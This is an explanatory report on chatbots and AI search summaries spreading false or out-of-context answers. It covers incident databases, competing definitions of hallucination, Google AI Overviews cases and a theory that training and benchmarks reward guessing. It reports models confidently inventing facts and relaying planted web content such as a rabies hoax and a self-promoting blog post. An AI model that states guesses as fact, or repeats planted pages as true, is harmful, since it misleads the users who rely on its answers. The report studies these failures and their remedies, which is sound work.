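# False and Out-of-Context Answers from Language Models as a Source of Misinformation

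## What goes wrong, and when does it become misinformation?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, as do AI summaries, the generated answers that search engines show above their results. Some of these answers are false. In a hallucination, the model produces a statement that its training data does not support or that contradicts the text it was given. In a contextual failure, the model follows a real text but misjudges what that text is, as when a summary repeats a joke as news. Either kind of error may stay in one chat and have no effect, but it can also end up in a newspaper, a court filing or a police decision.

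### How a chatbot produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. An answer of 200 words takes a few hundred rounds. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 95% to "Canberra" and 3% to "Sydney" (the figures are invented). In symbols, the probability of an answer with tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ to a question q is

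P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

and no term in that product stands for truth.

A chatbot that answers from memory generates a likely continuation of the text using a very large set of numerical weights, with no store of facts to consult. Training adjusted those weights first to predict the next token in existing text and later to favour answers that people rate as useful. The most likely continuation is usually correct if the training text repeated a fact many times, but the chatbot can still produce an answer when the fact appeared once or never, and a wrong answer may be worded as confidently as a correct one.

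Many chatbots now search for information before they answer. In this step, called retrieval, a program turns the question into search queries, fetches web pages or documents, and adds passages from them to the text the model receives. The model still generates its answer token by token, but the passages shift the probabilities towards their own content. Retrieval lets a chatbot answer questions about events after its training and gives the user links to check. It also adds new sources of error, because the answer now depends on which pages the search returned, whether those pages are accurate, and whether the generated sentences match them.

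The second of these dependencies failed in a case from June 2026. Search Assist, the AI summary feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, reportedly told users that rabies had killed Donald Trump and JD Vance. Members of a Reddit group had made the story up, and a site called WKNA49 had published it as news. Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article beside an unrelated ABC News report, according to *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms that involve AI. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and planned updates.

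### Misinformation without a liar

Misinformation is false or misleading information that spreads, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose. The rabies story began as disinformation, because the people who planted it knew it was false and wanted it to spread. Search Assist then showed it to people who had typed in a question. That is enough to make it misinformation, whether or not a language model can intend anything.

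When one person reads a false answer in a private chat and disbelieves it, "error" is a better word than "misinformation" because the falsehood has not spread. But a chatbot, unlike a mistaken acquaintance, can give the same false answer to thousands of people who each ask alone. The falsehood then reaches a large audience without anyone repeating it, so calling it "misinformation" seems reasonable, even if that stretches a term meant for people who pass things on.

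This report covers errors that neither the developer nor the user wanted, including those caused by planted web pages. It excludes the use of a model to write propaganda, clone a politician's voice or run a scam, because the software then produces what its user asked for.

### From error to incident

A false output usually goes through several steps before it causes harm. A person or program accepts it, someone republishes it, an audience takes it in, and that has some effect.

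In an invented example, a reporter on a small-town newspaper asks a chatbot after a flood whether the tap water is safe again. The answer is that the council lifted its boil-water notice on Tuesday, but the council has not lifted it. The reporter puts the sentence into a story, the paper publishes it, and some residents who read it drink from the tap and fall ill.

This chain of events could have been broken at any point. The chatbot could have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying it had no information about the notice. The reporter could have rung the council. An editor could have cut the sentence for length without suspecting it was false. The paper could have put the story online and withdrawn it before anyone saw it. Or the residents could have read the story and kept boiling their water because they trusted the council's leaflet more.

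Real cases often skip a link in the chain. An AI summary reaches its audience without being republished. Sometimes acceptance leads straight to the consequence. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on erroneous intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot in a decision connected with a ban on visiting fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 lists that case with others in which the error spread further. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that had presented apparently AI-generated text as direct quotations from a software developer, and South Africa's draft national AI policy reportedly cited works that do not exist.

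The AI Incident Database counts an error only if it caused harm or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) usually treats a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an ordinary product error. An invented legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is usually a product error too, but the same citation in a court filing is an incident. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In the flood example, it would be a near miss if a neighbour knocked the glass out of someone's hand, but not if the chatbot's built-in warning prevented the harm.

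Even minor or temporary harm can qualify as an incident, such as a court filing that its authors later correct or short-lived damage to someone's reputation. But misinformation can spread without causing an incident. If a thousand people read and believe a false AI summary but never act on it, there is probably no incident to record.

### How the databases collect their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most submissions are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts, and most contributors send in what they happen to read. Human editors then ask whether a specific event took place, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system,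 and whether at least one source supports the essentials. They group articles about the same event under one incident number. They do not investigate the claims, so many of the titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles the other large collection, largely automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. A news-tracking company processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event receives the majority label. Another model uses three of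 the articles to write the title, summary and description of the harm, and helps decide whether the event is already on the list. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

Language models are classifying press reports, some of which are about the errors of language models, and some of the classifications are questionable. One entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, concerns an eye disease that researchers in Gothenburg invented and described in fake papers they published online. Several chatbots then presented the disease as real. According to the generated explanation, this is an incident because the false information "can harm individuals", potentially through anxiety or unsuitable treatment, but no harmed person is identified. That reasoning fits the OECD's own definition of a hazard better, and Atherton and McGregor's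 rules would require a concrete consequence.

The two methods give very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December the monitor listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards, including a drone test and an investor's warning about human extinction. Duplicates explain part of the gap. The OECD's program gathers articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to appear as a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories about general trends.

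### What the records can and cannot show

A single well-documented entry is good evidence that something can happen, and often of how it happens. The rabies entry traces a falsehood from a forum to a fake news page to an AI summary, with a cited page at the crucial step. It shows more convincingly than any laboratory test would have that a prank can reach users through a commercial search product.

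The number of cases in an incident database doesn't show how often harm occurs, because many cases may never be listed. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a case has to pass. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as its cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would be listed.

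The filters also let some kinds of false answer through more often than others. An invented citation in a court filing stays on the public record permanently, and the judge and opposing lawyer have every reason to look it up. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose at home, gets a wrong answer and feels unwell for a day may never connect the two, and no reporter will hear of it. Court cases will therefore look prominent in any collection of this kind, whatever their true share. Geography also skews these collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to the US securities regulator, lists as its first limitation that incident databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

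Even within one database, changes over time are hard to interpret, because many new entries concern older events and the choice of what to add depends on what the editors have been researching. The category closest to this subject, credibility failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal documents, had 10 new entries in Atherton's roundup for February to April and 19 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 new records in the later roundup concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because reports of faked election videos there led Atherton to work backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

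The OECD is similarly careful about its own figures, calling its monitor a tracker of "media discourse". *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which the OECD published in February, tracks shares of press coverage across 14 themes. According to the monitor's front page, incidents seem to be getting more attention while falling as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether the systems became more or less reliable.

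Incident counts don't show how often chatbots go wrong unless we also know how much people used them. In an example about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought that kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Incidents involving false answers can likewise increase while the error rate falls. Measuring that rate requires either a count of the questions people actually asked or a fixed list of questions that testers put to a named product on a known date.

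## How does inventing a fact differ from misunderstanding a context?

Researchers disagree about what to count when they measure false answers. Most use the word "hallucination", but with at least four different meanings. The choice of meaning has practical consequences; in 2024, for example, Google used a narrow one to defend a search feature that had advised people to eat rocks.

### Four definitions of hallucination

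The word "hallucination" came from image processing, where it meant something useful, such as filling in the missing detail of a blurred picture. Text researchers then used it for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the division that most later work starts from. The systems it reviews usually had a source, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that source. In the survey's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article never mentions China.

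Ji and colleagues accept that a sentence the model adds may be true and can even be useful background. Most researchers are still wary of such additions because they cannot be verified from the source. How wary they are depends on the task, since an invented detail is a serious fault in a summary but a smaller one in casual conversation.

A chatbot that answers from memory has no source text, so this scheme doesn't fit it well. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the errors differently. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or has no basis in them. The survey's examples are the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, and the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's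 instruction, from a supplied text, or from the answer's own earlier steps. One example is answering "Paris" when asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish. Another is a solution to 2x + 3 = 11 that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

This scheme is still in use, for example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Its weakness is that it counts bad algebra, an untranslated sentence and an imaginary tiger all as hallucinations, so the term covers nearly every mistake a chatbot can make. It also does not match the older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that a factuality hallucination can be either.

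*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality, which is whether an answer is true. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one is inconsistent with the text in the user's request.

In one of their examples, a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Games. The model answers "Tokyo, 2021". That is false, because Paris hosted the Games in the summer of 2024, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, because it does not. In another example, the user supplies a document which claims that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

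This definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely see a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, since most advanced models have probably trained on it. They also ask models about things that don't exist and so cannot be in the data, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The right response is that the model has no information about the shop. A description of its unusual collection of novels is an extrinsic hallucination.

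Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident wrong answers. A flat "1987" is more dangerous than "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" because it doesn't warn the reader to check. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

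Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by asking the question again in different ways. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly after a change to the wording, the instructions or the randomness setting. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If the model answers every version incorrectly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for stable labels.

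Their rule oddly counts a case as uncertainty, not as hallucination, if the model never gets the answer right but admits doubt in response to even one rewording. A user who typed the original wording may have received a confident falsehood without any warning, which is the problem the definition was meant to address.

The four schemes classify the same answer differently. The last column assumes that no rewording produces the correct answer or an expression of doubt.

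| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a non-existent bookshop from memory | No source to compare | Factuality | Extrinsic | Confabulation |
| Gives Tokyo as the latest Games because the training data is old | No source to compare | Factuality | Factual error only | Confabulation |
| Gives Paris when the supplied document has Mars | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic | Depends on which answer the tester marks as correct |
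| Repeats advice from a satirical page as if it were serious | None | Factuality | Factual error only | Confabulation |

### Rocks, glue and Google's defence

The case in the last row occurred in May 2024, when Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of bad answers. The feature had advised people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. Google said many other screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. The rocks and glue answers were genuine, and Google explained them in a blog post.

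Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and almost no web page treated the question seriously. Such a query is a data void, meaning that the web holds so little reliable material on it that poor sources dominate. The AI Overview linked to one of the few pages that did address the question, a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum, a kind of site that Google described as often useful but sometimes "sarcastic or troll-y".

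Beyond these two cases, Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate or make things up as other language model products might, because they are tied to its search rankings and designed to show only information that top results support. It said errors usually occur because the system misinterprets the query or "a nuance of language on the web", or because little good information is available.

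The rocks answer is not a hallucination under two of the four definitions. The summary repeated advice that was on the page, so it neither contradicted its source nor added to it. Ji and colleagues would therefore find no hallucination, and Bang and colleagues would call it a factual error instead. Huang and colleagues would call it a hallucination because advice to eat rocks conflicts with what is known about digestion, and so would Kim and colleagues if the answer was confident. "Contextual failure" describes the answer better than any of these labels.

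The general claim has less support. Google described what the system was designed to do but didn't publish a count of its errors by type. It reported that AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, without giving a figure for either. The only number in the post, fewer than one policy violation per 7 million distinct queries, measures harmful or obscene content, not false answers.

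Google also conceded that in a small number of cases AI Overviews had misinterpreted the language of a page and presented inaccurate information. If a page gives one date and the summary gives another, Ji and colleagues would call that an intrinsic hallucination. The phrase "misinterpreting a nuance" therefore covers two different errors, taking a joke seriously and reporting something the page does not contain.

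The fixes Google announced fit its diagnosis. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited its use of satire and of forum posts that might offer misleading advice, and stopped showing summaries for some queries where they had not been helpful. These changes affect which questions get a summary and which pages it draws on, but they would not stop a model from inventing facts, such as a bookshop that doesn't exist.

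### Three questions about a false answer

Most readers can check only the answer and its links, because they cannot inspect training data or ask a question in ten different ways. They can usually identify the kind of error by asking three questions.

1. Was there a source?
2. Does the answer match it?
3. Was the source fit to take literally for this question?

A false answer with no source is usually an invention, although it may also repeat something false or outdated from the training data. If there was a source and the answer contradicts it or adds to it, the error arose as the model turned the source into an answer. If the answer matches a source that nobody should have taken literally, the error is a contextual failure. If a good newspaper prints the wrong date and the chatbot repeats it, as a careful person would, the mistake is the newspaper's.

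Three examples come from a New York Times article of April 2026, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. In the simplest one, Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described a South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship, which Germain had made up, and ranked ten eaters with Germain at the top. A day later, Germain searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Google's answer listed Germain first among half a dozen and cited the victory in South Dakota.

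The answer matched its source, Germain's post, but the post was unfit for a different reason from the page about rocks. That page was satire, which misleads people who take it literally, whereas the post was a plain factual claim that was false and had only Germain's word behind it. Judging whether a source is fit therefore means asking both whether the writer was serious and whether the writer deserves to be trusted. The fake news page about rabies that misled DuckDuckGo's summaries in June 2026 also fails on trust.

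A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make, which is probably true of searches about competitive hot-dog eating. But Germain was testing a claim by Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive, who says that a blog post is enough for Google's answers to present its writer as a world expert. People with something to sell have more reason to try this than Germain did, and they will choose searches that customers make.

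The example of Bob Marley's museum is less clear-cut. Asked when Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. The Overview linked to a Facebook page on which Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit, with no opening date, and to a travel blog that was vague about the date. It also linked to the museum's Wikipedia article, which gave 1986 in one place and 1987 in another.

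The answer matched one of the two years given in a Wikipedia article, one of its sources. The article contradicted itself, so it was unfit for this question, and a sensible person would have given both years or looked further. The system made a mild contextual error by treating a disputed date as settled. Its answer was wrong and also ungrounded, since the cited pages did not fully support it.

The case of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma is hard to classify as either an invented fact or a misunderstood context. Asked what year Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview answered that no record of his induction existed. Yet it linked to the organisation's own website, the best source available, which listed Ma among 165 inductees since 1998.

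This is an intrinsic hallucination by the definitions of Ji and colleagues and of Bang and colleagues. But those definitions describe the mismatch, not its cause, and at least three causes are possible. The software may have passed the model only part of the list, without Ma's name. In that case the model followed its text correctly, and the mistake was to treat a fragment as the whole, which is a contextual failure. Or the text may have included the name, and the model generated a denial anyway. Or the answer may have come mostly from the model's training rather than the linked page, which would make it close to plain invention. Readers can't tell which happened from the results page alone, because it shows the link but not the passages that the model received. Google could find out from its logs.

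A misleading question can also produce a false answer when there is no source at all. In October 2023 the philosopher Fisher (2024) asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep at the water's edge, and photographers who caught Major emerging with a good-natured smile. It invented all of this without a source, but it also accepted the question's false premise, so the answer was a contextual failure too. A month later ChatGPT replied to the same question that there was no record of the incident, although other users still got false accounts from similar questions.

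### Two objections

The distinction between inventing a fact and misunderstanding a context matters to people trying to prevent further cases, but it doesn't change the harm to the person who was misled. Someone who eats glue because a model repeated a forum user's joke as advice is no better off than someone who eats it because a model made the advice up. An incident database therefore has good reason to record both in the same way.

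The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raised a deeper objection in 2024, arguing that ChatGPT's output is all of one kind and that the right word for it is "bullshit". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't bother to keep track of it. Frankfurt writes that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log blog post about the philosophers' paper.

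Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a model's output is indifferent to truth because the same process generates correct and wrong answers, and no step in it is aimed at truth. They call this "soft" bullshit. The "hard" kind also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, so it raises the question of whether a program can have intentions. On this view, "hallucination" is a bad metaphor because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes slips.

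That is a fair description of a chatbot answering from memory. Fisher agrees with much of it but doubts that a program without a mind can be indifferent to anything, or even count as a speaker. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't a request for quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question with factual content without having assessed whether that content is true. A model can avoid this if software checks its output against outside sources, or if the answer comes from a source to begin with. The sources need not be good, just as a person who sincerely repeats what a bad newspaper says isn't bullshitting.

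By that standard, the story of John Major and the pond was bullshit, and the advice about rocks probably wasn't. Fisher thus draws nearly the same line between invention and contextual failure, but from a different starting point. The standard may be too generous to retrieval, though. Nothing in Google's account suggests that any part of the system assessed whether people should eat rocks. The system found a page on the topic and summarised it. The Yo-Yo Ma answer also shows that an answer can link to the right page and still contradict it.

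Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that Fisher and other critics answer the argument only in part or not on its own terms. Routledge objects instead that the argument has implausible implications and that the word "bullshit" undermines efforts to teach students to use the tools more safely. The second objection is about the word's effect, so it could be right even if the description is accurate.

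A simpler problem is that the label applies to every answer, true or false, so it cannot help anyone sort the false ones by type. Hicks, Humphries and Slater may be right about how models produce text, but an engineer would still need three different fixes for the errors about the pond, the rocks and Yo-Yo Ma.

### What the distinction changes

The obvious remedy for an invented fact is for the model to abstain, for example by declining to describe a bookshop it has no information about. Bang and colleagues note that this prevents the hallucination without adding knowledge. An outdated answer about the Olympics needs new information, which retrieval can supply. For the rocks answer, retrieval had supplied the bad page, so the remedy was to filter out that page or show no summary.

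Kim and colleagues found a similar split when they tested 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The methods that reduce errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained the hardest type to correct even with outside knowledge. So it is worth rephrasing a question before concluding that the model lacks the information. Most of the papers in their audit that called for outside knowledge had not tried rephrasing.

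How well automatic detection works may also depend on the type of error. One common method asks a model the same question several times with the randomness turned up, and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested such methods on six openly available models, sampling ten answers per question. They were effective for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones. A likely reason is that invented details vary from one attempt to the next, while a model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way every time. The paper reports more success with intrinsic errors when measuring how strongly the supplied text influenced each new word.

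The pattern may not hold everywhere. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four tasks. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and it varied with both the task and the model. The study used three small models from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current products. Neither group tested whether a model is uncertain when it accurately summarises a false page. A model asked the hot-dog question ten times would probably name the same champion each time, because Germain's post would strongly influence every word of the answer.

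People who check answers by hand face the same problem. To catch an invention, they need to find out whether the bookshop, court case or pond exists. To catch a mismatch like the one about Yo-Yo Ma, they only need to compare the answer with the cited page. But Germain's post supports the answer, so the checker has to ask who wrote it and how the writer would know, and then look for an independent source. Pratik Verma, who runs the AI company Okahu, told the Times, "Never trust one source." In a data void there may be no second source, and its absence is then the reader's best warning.

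## Why do language models invent facts?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some invention unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove it because the usual tests reward guessing. In their opening example, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

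### Predictable form, unpredictable content

A model can learn the form of a birthday from millions of examples. After "was born on", it assigns nearly all the probability to dates. But birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work out the right date, so a model with no information about the person can do no better than spread the probability over the calendar, about 1/365 for each day. The software then picks one date, and the answer doesn't show the reader how low its probability was.

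Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek named a Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Llama named an MIT thesis on games. The real one, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. All three invented answers suit a computer scientist of that generation, so they are hard to spot. To be convincing, an invented quotation only has to sound like the speaker, and an invented reference only needs plausible surnames, a year, a journal and page numbers. Models rarely misspell words because spelling, unlike the title of a particular dissertation, follows patterns they can learn.

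### From judging statements to generating them

The first stage of training produces a base model, which developers then tune into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model would generate falsehoods if every sentence in its training text were true.

They begin with a simpler task. Someone mixes valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, with an equal number of false ones chosen at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible false statements, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|. The share of statements that this rule labels wrongly sets a minimum for the share of falsehoods in what the model generates:

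generation errors ≥ 2 × labelling errors − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares how often the statements above the threshold occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the training distribution, and δ is the difference.

The bound follows from the two ways the rule can mislabel a statement. First, it can label a false statement valid, which happens when the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the labelling errors. Second, the rule can reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model still puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid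 statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can't account for all of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore mislabels the valid half of the mixture, an error rate of 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

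The gap δ is likely to be small in a base model. If it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training tends to close it. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text very badly.

### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how many birthdays a training text lacks, even though nobody can list them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eight famous people account for ten mentions each, and 20 others appear once. These one-off mentions, or singletons, make up 20% of the total, so Turing's method puts the chance that the next mention is of someone new at about 20%.

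A calibrated base model should therefore err on at least about a fifth of birthday questions, if the questions cover the same mix of people as the text. The share of singletons, or birthdays that appear only once in the text, indicates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday does not appear there at all. The model may well reproduce the singletons themselves correctly.

The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". If s is the share of singletons among N training examples, then with at least 99% probability

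error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20% and δ at zero, 100 million examples guarantee an error rate of about 18%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. The bound is therefore informative only for large collections of facts.

The pattern fits everyday experience. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but someone's date of birth may appear on only one page, such as an obituary. Vempala, one of the four co-authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the theory published in Nature, that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

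The singleton argument doesn't explain invented references, the best-known kind of invention. Academics publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' bibliographies. The share of singletons should therefore be low, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references, including in court filings. Kalai and colleagues accept this and attribute the inventions to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum.

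### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training, the later stage of training, could teach a model to abstain where a base model would guess. It does so only in part, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. A test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Without the penalty the expected score is 0.6, and answering is better. It would still be better with a 1% chance of being right. In general, with a penalty of L points, answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

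Most tests don't penalize a wrong answer more than no answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses other language models to grade answers to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance even on WildBench.

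Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, and they also train models with similar scoring. *KARL* (2026) reports that training a model with 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for anything else raised accuracy, but the model stopped abstaining entirely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Human raters can also push models towards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and post-training then rewards sounding confident.

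### What SimpleQA shows about guessing

SimpleQA, a 2024 test, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often quote only the percentage correct, although the test's creators did not intend that.

Kalai and colleagues ran it on two small OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on nearly all of the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many false answers.

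Both models were then told that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining had therefore lowered its accuracy by less than six percentage points and its error rate by about 56. The model had been fairly good at choosing when to abstain, since only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had originally chosen to give.

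In February 2026 the same group tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
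|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy cut wrong answers in every model, but it also cut accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating each test's scoring rule in the question. When they did this, the remedy improved the score at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty, they used a different version that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

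Stating the penalty also made all four models abstain more, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9, each model without the remedy scored below zero, which is lower than it would have scored by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Results for current models

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a newer test of factual recall that does penalise errors. Its questions cover business, health, law, software, science and engineering, and the humanities. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test started in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

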